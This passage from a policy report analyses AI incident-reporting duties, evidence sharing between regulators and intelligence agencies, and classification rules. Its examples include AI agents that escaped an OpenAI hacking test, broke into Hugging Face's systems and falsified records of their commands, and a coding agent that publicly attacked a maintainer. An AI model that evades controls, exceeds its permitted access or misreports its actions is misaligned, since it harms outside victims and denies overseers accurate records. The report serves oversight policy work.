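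| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | Same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | At most 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | Initial report may be incomplete; a complete one follows | Set by each member state |
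| EU AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice, in force | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code: timeline, harm, chain of events, model's role, corrective action, root cause | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| CIRCIA, awaiting final rule | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation; ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Formal incident report, with supplements as facts emerge | Subpoena, then court action |

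### The October demand for immediate disclosure

The White House appeared to go further in October 2026. After Anthropic's visa applications came to light, the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on AI, told developers to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported a warning from the Force's leaders that they would not tolerate companies that gave notice late, fixed problems poorly or refused to accept responsibility.

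The statement probably isn't legally binding on its own. A president can direct federal agencies, but he generally needs a statute or a contract to require reports from a private company. Press accounts mention neither. *Incydent z AI*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reported that the Force expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement but mentioned no penalty for late reports.

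Officials' next steps also suggest that the duty did not yet exist in law. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October without discussing new laws or rules, and assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a reporting system. On 17 October its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's recommendations are due in February 2027. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

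The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, may provide a stronger legal basis. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Force could try using the Act to require incident reports, although companies might dispute whether it covers them.

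The demand still puts pressure on developers because the government buys their products, the FTC can subpoena their records, and prosecutors can investigate an intrusion whether or not anyone reported it. A company that ignored the Force would take a serious political and commercial risk. But if it waited six weeks to report, there would be no deadline from the Force that a court could enforce.

### What the October practices add

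The October document in which NIST, the NSA and CISA defined control incidents also sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These practices give much more detail about evidence than SB 53 or the RAISE Act do.

According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, the test environment and network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. Operators should also keep records of actions that a control blocked, because these can show what the agent was attempting. Logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's reasoning and every tool it used.

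The agencies also advise developers to have humans verify key facts and to cross-check those facts with a model from a different family. Under that advice, the METR and Redwood researchers would have used another company's model to check GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the OpenAI transcripts.

The practices ask developers to first meet their existing legal duties to report, including any to CISA and law enforcement. Developers should then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA, an intelligence agency, would therefore directly receive evidence about incidents that may have no foreign element. The reports should explain why the AI agent took unsanctioned actions, which a list of compromised systems would not show.

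Developers should also notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only passed through them on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with that organisation's responders. Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for this kind of material in July. The final practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to inform the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate.

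A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts use them that way, plaintiffs could use the document against a company that wiped its logs. But the practices do not address legal privilege, and the article advises companies to run investigations under lawyers' direction where appropriate, which could keep an after-action report from the people who most need to read it.

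### The Hugging Face dates under each law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's emergency office (Cal OES), told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026). The office later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

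Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the incident categories that require physical injury or catastrophic damage. It is less clearly so for the deception category, which Arnold and Llerena divide into three tests: whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, whether they did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

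In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood have since found that some agents falsified records of their commands, though only in small ways, which makes the first test easier to meet.

The second test also looks easier to meet than some accounts suggest. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deception in question, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack and, as far as outsiders know, not whether they would deceive the company.

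The remaining part is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to prove because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. But the agents coordinated an attack on a real company without being told to, and a regulator could reasonably see that as evidence of greater danger. Cal OES evidently did not, and the law's wording supports its caution. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in any case, because nobody faced imminent physical danger.

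If the event had qualified, the deadline would have depended on what OpenAI needed to know before it had "discovered" an incident. The table applies three time limits to three possible starting dates, as if the RAISE Act had already been in force.

| What OpenAI learned | SB 53, 15 days | RAISE Act, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days for a cyber breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: alert traced to the hacking test | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
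| 5 July: agents had taken control of an internal server | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July: link to Hugging Face established | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. If the reporting period began on 5 July, New York's deadline would have fallen three days before the break-in started, and California's a week after it ended. OpenAI could argue that the period began on 20 July, when it first linked its agents to a victim. But the deception category does not require an outside victim, so a regulator could argue that the period began as soon as OpenAI knew enough about how its agents were evading its controls. Even an early report would have gone to Cal OES or New York's new office, and neither law would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

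The strongest case that OpenAI had a legal duty to report the break-in is under EU law. Article 55 of the AI Act already applied, and the code of practice gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If the five days ran from 20 July, the AI Office should have received a first report by 25 July. There is some doubt about how far the duty extends, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission could not yet impose fines. Article 73 did not require a report, because the break-in happened before even its original start date and involved an internal test rather than a high-risk product.

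If CIRCIA's rule had been in force, Hugging Face would have had the main duty to report, provided it was large enough to be covered. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, so its 72-hour deadline would have fallen no later than 19 July, the day before anyone established whose agents were involved. CISA would have received a report of an attack by an unknown AI agent. OpenAI might have had to file a separate report about its own internal server, due by 8 July if it recognised a substantial incident on 5 July. It is unclear whether the law would treat a company's own agents as intruders.

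Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI has mentioned contact with unnamed authorities. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and EU officials must protect confidential information in the reports they receive. OpenAI could therefore have filed a report in California or the EU without the public finding out.

### What the duties leave out

The mandatory rules mostly leave out near-misses. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer would not normally have to report an agent that tries and fails to escape its test environment, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. CIRCIA requires a report only when a system has suffered actual, substantial harm. The October practices cover near-misses, but sharing them is voluntary.

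The two state laws also don't require a developer to preserve evidence after an incident, so a company could delete the transcripts before reporting on day 15. Article 73 has a partial safeguard. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The EU code requires signatories to keep incident documentation for five years, but this may not include the model itself. NIST plans further guidance on logging and forensic evidence for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

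The state reporting rules also make it hard for officials to follow up on a report. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face case, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the models had, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A developer could comply with California's reporting rules without answering any of these questions. It may file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. The reporting sections give Cal OES and New York's office no power to inspect logs or question staff, so attorneys general must rely on subpoenas under other laws. The EU's AI Office is better placed, because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

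*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security, according to Diario TI. This requirement would help developers notice incidents sooner, but would not by itself oblige them to tell anyone.

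SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a developer to notify the victim of an incident. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, by TechRadar's count. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Other laws may require notice when personal data leaks, but an AI agent can break into a system without taking any personal data.

The office that receives a report largely decides whether to share it. Cal OES may send an incident report to the federal government, and New York's office may pass one to other public bodies, but neither has to. A developer could therefore meet California's deadline without the NSA or the victim's regulator seeing the report.

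## What may regulators and intelligence agencies pass to each other?

Laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union mostly allow regulators and intelligence agencies to exchange evidence about an AI incident, but seldom require it. Lawyers use the term "legal gateway" for a provision that permits one body to give another information it would otherwise have to keep confidential. The gateways for giving information to intelligence agencies are generally broad. Those for getting information from them are narrower, and an intelligence agency can nearly always decline to use them.

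### Why the evidence has to move

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting triggers catch the incidents they should. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, applied them to ten incidents, and asked what evidence would have been available at each step. Five incidents called for escalation and two for a lower-level alert. The other three qualified for neither, including one involving a military targeting system, which existing laws would exclude.

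The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious AI cause. They were harder to apply when different bodies held the evidence. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but not see the resulting harm, while the people who see the harm usually can't see what led to it. In one of the ten cases, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and the agent's operator and underlying model remained unidentified.

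In another case, influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, used AI to mass-produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the pattern. Gomez and colleagues conclude that AI developers could not have found it even by pooling all their data.

Ten incidents is a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. But the split between developer and victim matches what happened at Hugging Face. The paper uses that split to argue for mandatory reporting, because developers see the early signs and have the least incentive to disclose them. However, developers' reports would not have exposed the Russian campaigns. Regulators would also have needed what the intelligence analysts knew.

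### From regulators to intelligence agencies

In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature or "appropriate state agencies", according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause doesn't specify a federal agency, set a deadline or require the developer's consent. It also doesn't mention victims or foreign governments, so if Cal OES had received a report on the Medicare break-in, the clause would not have expressly permitted it to tell Australia.

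Once a report reaches the federal government, federal law governs its secrecy and release. California's exemption from public-records requests applies only to the state's own records law. California could also stop learning about incidents altogether if it designates a federal reporting standard as equivalent to its own, because that standard does not have to require that the state receive a copy of each report.

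The public will see very little of what Cal OES receives. Each year, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary that omits anything that would compromise national security. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Ziosi says that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its system for years.

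The main federal law for this sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency CISA. It protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" (technical signs of an attack, such as the flaw an intruder used) and defensive measures with the government or each other. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of commercial information and protection of legal privilege among its benefits. When companies submit indicators through the Department of Homeland Security's system, the department automatically forwards them to other departments, including the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. A company's report to a civil agency may therefore also reach an intelligence agency.

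CISA 2015 is in force but will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Its original term ended in September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free-speech concerns.

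The House's annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that 35 business associations had asked Congress to keep that provision, while the Senate had not started debating its own version. If the law lapsed, companies could still share information, but they would lose its protections unless Congress restored them retroactively, as it did in February.

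Even if renewed, the law would only partly cover AI incidents. OpenAI could use it to share details of the flaws that its agents exploited at Hugging Face, but most of the agents' reasoning, and the staff messages about whether to stop the test, would not count as threat indicators. The 20 visa applications in the Anthropic case probably fall outside the law too, because the model filled in a public form and did not bypass any security controls.

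The law also limits how regulators can use the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). The government generally may not use shared indicators to bring an enforcement action over a company's lawful activities. The FTC could still subpoena the original records from a developer, but it generally couldn't base such a case on the copy another agency received under CISA 2015.

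Britain's gateway is broader. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets any person give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the country's domestic, foreign and signals intelligence services, for the purposes of any of that service's functions, not only counter-terrorism. The disclosure doesn't breach a duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions, but section 20 preserves data protection law and certain limits in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception. The AI Security Institute could therefore give GCHQ transcripts of its tests in which AI agents acted without authority. Section 19 wouldn't require the institute to do so, or GCHQ to share anything in return.

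Under Article 2(3), the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. If an intelligence service loses control of such a system, regulators have no right to a report under the Act. A system sold to both an army and hospitals is still covered for its civilian use. The exclusion refers to AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, so it is debatable whether a developer must tell the AI Office when its model fails in military use.

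Article 78 governs what EU officials may do with the information they receive, including incident reports on general-purpose models. They must protect trade secrets and national security interests. A stricter procedure applies to certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. When one regulator has shared information about such a system with another in confidence, the recipient must consult that regulator and the authority that used the system before releasing any of it that would jeopardise public and national security.

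Consultation is weaker than originator control because Article 78 gives neither of the parties consulted a veto. But they can keep sensitive operational data out of the exchange. Where police or immigration authorities developed the system, they keep its technical documents on their premises, and only regulatory staff with suitable clearance may read them.

### From intelligence agencies to regulators

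US intelligence agencies must pass on some information, but mostly to prosecutors and potential victims. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, requires agencies to report certain federal crimes to the Attorney General. An intelligence directive requires them to warn the intended victim when they learn of a credible threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. An AI agent's break-in at a software company would not normally require such a warning. The NSA has no similar general duty to tell Cal OES or the FTC what it knows about an AI incident.

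The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) comes closest to requiring agencies to share evidence. It requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the secretaries of defence and homeland security to issue procedures for sharing classified and unclassified cyber threat indicators with the private sector, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. These help a company block an attack but are of little use in working out who was at fault. The law also doesn't require officials to release any particular piece of evidence.

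In Britain, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ may disclose information as part of the proper discharge of their functions, or for criminal proceedings. MI5 and MI6 may also disclose it to prevent or detect serious crime, and MI6 may do so in the interests of national security. A product-safety inquiry into an AI developer doesn't clearly fit any of these purposes, so the regulator would probably have to persuade the agency that helping was part of the agency's own functions.

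The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

Originator control can prevent an agency from sharing evidence even when it wants to. If the NSA's file on an incident includes a message that GCHQ intercepted, GCHQ can refuse, without giving a reason, to let the NSA share the message with New York's new AI office. The NSA would also need GCHQ's consent to share any passages of its own assessment that draw on the message.

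One way round this is a tearline, a version of a secret report that gives the main finding without revealing its source. New York might learn from a tearline that foreign hackers had directed the agent. But New York couldn't check that finding, and a developer that disputed it would have little evidence to challenge.

The regulator also needs to know that the NSA has a relevant file. State officials can get clearances through a federal sponsor, usually at the Secret level, but they would still need to know what to ask for.

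### Who receives the evidence in Washington

The Super Intelligence Force is the most senior federal recipient. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the US intelligence agencies, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is an undersecretary in the Defense Department. Stan reports that the system he is building should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

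The Force's other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who became head of the federal personnel office that year. The Force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability".

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with the Force. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. It coordinates civil and criminal cases involving AI, sets priorities and tries to stop investigations from interfering with each other. It has asked prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before bringing charges or settling. This is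 likely to slow some investigations, according to the article, although prosecutors do not appear to need the task force's approval.

California may hesitate to send reports there. The task force takes over the work of a group that the Attorney General announced in January 2026, after President Trump ordered its creation to challenge state AI laws in court. A report that California sends under SB 53 could therefore reach a department that wants to overturn laws like SB 53.

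Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, began work in July. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies and open-source projects take part alongside government agencies. Gold Eagle's staff check reported flaws, rank them and help fix them. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

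Inside Privacy (2026) traces Gold Eagle to Executive Order 14409, which also has classified parts. The order required the Treasury to consult the Secretary of War through the director of the NSA, so an intelligence agency had a role from the start. But Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, so if an AI agent discovered one during an unauthorised break-in, Gold Eagle could help to repair it without anyone examining why the agent had broken in.

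The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is probably the federal body best suited to that question. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA named it as one of two recipients for voluntary reports of control incidents. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

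CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. CAISSI apparently stopped publishing before the new reporting arrangement began, so the arrangement may not have caused the halt.

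### Should security officials be in charge?

One argument for a security-led system is that identifying who is behind an attack often depends on intelligence that a developer lacks. Another is that security agencies can warn other targets quickly. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition for the security of industrial systems, said in a July statement quoted by Federal News Network that shared information lets the government spot campaigns across several sectors and warn organisations before attackers reach them.

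Wiley Rein credits CISA 2015 with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted US telecoms networks. Companies and the FBI contained the intruders in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries.

The evidence also needs secure handling, because a full transcript of an agent's attack may help someone repeat it. Intelligence agencies already have protected networks, cleared staff and rules for limiting access. A small state office would have to build much of this.

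Critics object that the people who decide what to reveal have other interests. Trump has said the Force will keep the United States dominant in AI, and an incident report may embarrass one of the companies on which that dominance depends. The Defense Department also uses AI, so if a model failed during military work, the department designing the reporting system might have to report its own failure. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others quoted in the article think that moving CAISSI closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

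The case for security agencies to lead is strongest when a foreign government may be involved. It is weaker for control incidents, where the attacker is the developer's own agent and most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the July intruder by comparing their records. Speed and attribution are good reasons to give intelligence agencies the evidence early, but they don't justify making a civil regulator wait for its own copy. Secure handling is a reason to remove exploitable details from a public report, and some transcripts may need to stay secret for longer, but a testing centre doesn't have to stop publishing altogether.

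### Sharing among developers

Developers also exchange information among themselves. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and the Forum then built the legal and technical arrangements for doing so without exposing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in AI models, such as jailbreaks
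- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act autonomously.

A developer could share lessons from a control incident under the last heading. The agreement also limits recipients to using the information for safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, detecting threats, testing models or planning for incidents. The Forum's published list of permitted uses does not include reporting another company's incident to a regulator. If Google learned through the Forum that an OpenAI agent had escaped, it could strengthen its own test environment but might not have permission to tell Cal OES.

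The Forum says information shared in the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but its brief doesn't describe them in enough detail for an outsider to judge. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments, and it argues that voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report. This may encourage companies to speak more openly to each other, but six competing companies could also know about a serious weakness before any regulator does.

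### Sharing across borders

Allied intelligence agencies already exchange secret material, usually under originator control, which means the recipient needs the originating agency's consent to pass it on. Civil regulators need separate arrangements. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, if they have an agreement with those regulators that protects the information adequately.

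Allies find it easier to agree on general advice than to exchange evidence. In July 2026, CISA and the NSA issued guidance with British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies on how software makers should handle vulnerability reports, according to Inside Privacy. The guidance helps outside researchers report flaws, but doesn't give the agencies a shared record of an AI incident. Australia's signals intelligence agency works closely with the NSA, yet the Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI's email.

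During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American and Chinese statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical and do not define an incident, but the American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

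Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could help prevent that, even without logs or transcripts.

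The US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and developers are mostly not required to report control incidents to federal agencies. Each side would also have to admit a failure to its main rival, which might reveal what its models can do. Before the September summit, senior US officials doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). An alert channel would need less verification than a limit on AI development, because a warning can be useful even without most of the details, but it still depends on each side choosing to send warnings.

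EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not show who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the channel is working yet.

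## How does evidence about an AI incident become secret?

Most evidence about an AI incident begins as a company's private records. US officials can classify information that the government produces or controls, but they cannot classify a company's records just because they contain something alarming. A few other laws restrict information that belongs to private companies. Much of the secrecy around AI in 2026 arose without classification, because companies agreed to keep quiet or officials chose not to publish.

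### The legal test

The main rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Courts were still applying its categories in September 2025, when a judge considered the one on intelligence sources and methods in a public-records case summarised by the Justice Department (2025). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", which the president or a senior official delegates in writing.
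- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. They include military operations, intelligence methods, cryptology, information from foreign governments, and the vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security.
- The official decides that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

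Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause "damage", Secret if "serious damage" and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about classifying something should leave it unclassified. Nothing may stay classified indefinitely, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted among the order's outstanding features.

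The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. Violations are hard to prove because the rule depends on the official's motive. If a log records both a mistake and a real secret, an official can lawfully classify the secret, and the mistake may be withheld with it. Officials are supposed to mark each portion separately so that the unclassified portions can be released later.

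Anyone who quotes or summarises classified information in a new document must carry the marking over, and needs no classification authority to do so. For example, an investigator who writes a report from ten public server logs and one secret intercept has to mark every passage that draws on the intercept.

### The same transcript in three places

The government didn't own, commission or control OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, so they didn't meet the second condition, however useful they might be to a foreign hacker. OpenAI made its redactions on commercial grounds instead.

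If OpenAI gave the NSA a copy of the transcripts, the NSA could classify its own analysis of them, and perhaps also the fact that it was interested in a particular passage. It is less clear whether the NSA could classify the copy itself, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and OpenAI is not an agency. A 1959 law also lets the NSA refuse public requests for almost any information about its activities, classified or not.

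In either case, OpenAI's original would remain unclassified. A state attorney general who couldn't get the NSA's copy could still subpoena the company's. But if the NSA gave OpenAI's staff a classified briefing on who had been watching the agents, they could not repeat it to the attorney general.

Logs from a secret government deployment are the easiest to classify. If a model failed while analysing intercepts on a Top Secret network, its logs would have been produced for the government and would probably reveal intelligence methods. An official would have to justify classifying each part, but a regulator without access could not easily tell whether the official had done so properly.

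### Compartments and aggregation

Compartments reduce the number of people who can check information that is already classified. Under the 2009 order, a few senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of defence and energy, may create a "special access program" if the threat to particular information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it. An inspector with a Top Secret clearance may not know that the program exists.

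The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the legal test for classification and that no single item reveals. Lawyers often call this the mosaic theory.

For example, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center might receive 40 voluntary reports from developers, each about an agent that entered a different contractor's server. Together, the reports might show that all 40 contractors use the same faulty login system and work on the same weapon. The NSA could classify the collection, although each developer could still publish its own report.

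The argument is sound in a case like that, but hard to limit. People build incident databases to find connections between events, so the more useful a database is, the easier it is to justify classifying it. An outsider also can't test the claim without seeing the whole collection.

### Laws that reach private information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the most far-reaching of the laws that can make this evidence secret. It makes "Restricted Data" secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The term covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material or the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. If a model worked out an important detail of a nuclear weapon's design during a safety test, the developer's transcript could be Restricted Data before any official had read it.

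Courts have never settled how far this rule can go. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to restrict information that private citizens work out for themselves. The Act doesn't cover biological weapons or hacking.

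A 1951 law requires the patent office to keep a patent application secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security, even if the government has no stake in the invention. These invention secrecy orders last up to a year but are renewable, and the inventor can appeal and seek compensation. In 1978 the NSA had one placed on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but officials withdrew it after protests. The law would rarely cover an incident transcript, because people don't patent transcripts, but it could cover a new code-breaking method if a developer applied for a patent.

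*Contract terms* are likely to matter more often. A common clause in Defense Department contracts forbids contractors from releasing even unclassified information about the work without written approval, with exceptions for public material and fundamental research. If one of the department's systems failed, a developer bound by this clause might need the department's permission to tell anyone. A contract doesn't normally override a valid subpoena, although the department could go to court to resist one.

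Export controls restrict who may receive technology without making it secret. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export. This could complicate an investigation when the developer has foreign staff or when the victim is foreign, as in the Medicare case. The controls on technology for hacking tools have exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so sending the victim an attack log will often be lawful.

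### Reasons to keep evidence secret

If a foreign hacking group learns that the NSA can read its messages, the group will change how it communicates, and the NSA may be unable to warn the next victim. If the source is a person, exposure may get them killed. These risks can last for decades.

A description of an unpatched flaw is dangerous for a shorter time, because it is much less useful to criminals once engineers have repaired every system with that flaw.

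A dangerous method is harder to deal with because nobody can recall it after publication. A mathematical shortcut for breaking a cipher would threaten every system that uses it, and replacing the cipher can take years. The NSA warned in December that adversaries were already storing encrypted information to read later, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

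The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Protecting an incident file may therefore mean limiting how much of it the government stores in one place, as well as who can read it.

### The classified test for frontier models

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It calls for a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other executive branch officials. The government shares assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

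Hiding the details of the test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Even a developer's engineers may not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearances.

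The test results could be important evidence after an incident. If a model broke into a hospital's network, investigators would want to know whether the NSA had already judged it capable of doing so. Under the order, only the people who ran the test and advised on the decision are sure to know. The test measures hacking ability, not whether a model stays within its instructions.

Civilian testing became less open at about the same time. In May, less than a week after announcing agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). In June, officials told the department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the new order,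 according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. Neither account mentions classification.

### Thirty withheld records

Executive Order 14409 also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order stated that this section could not be used to create a mandatory licence. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules could not govern such an important technology.

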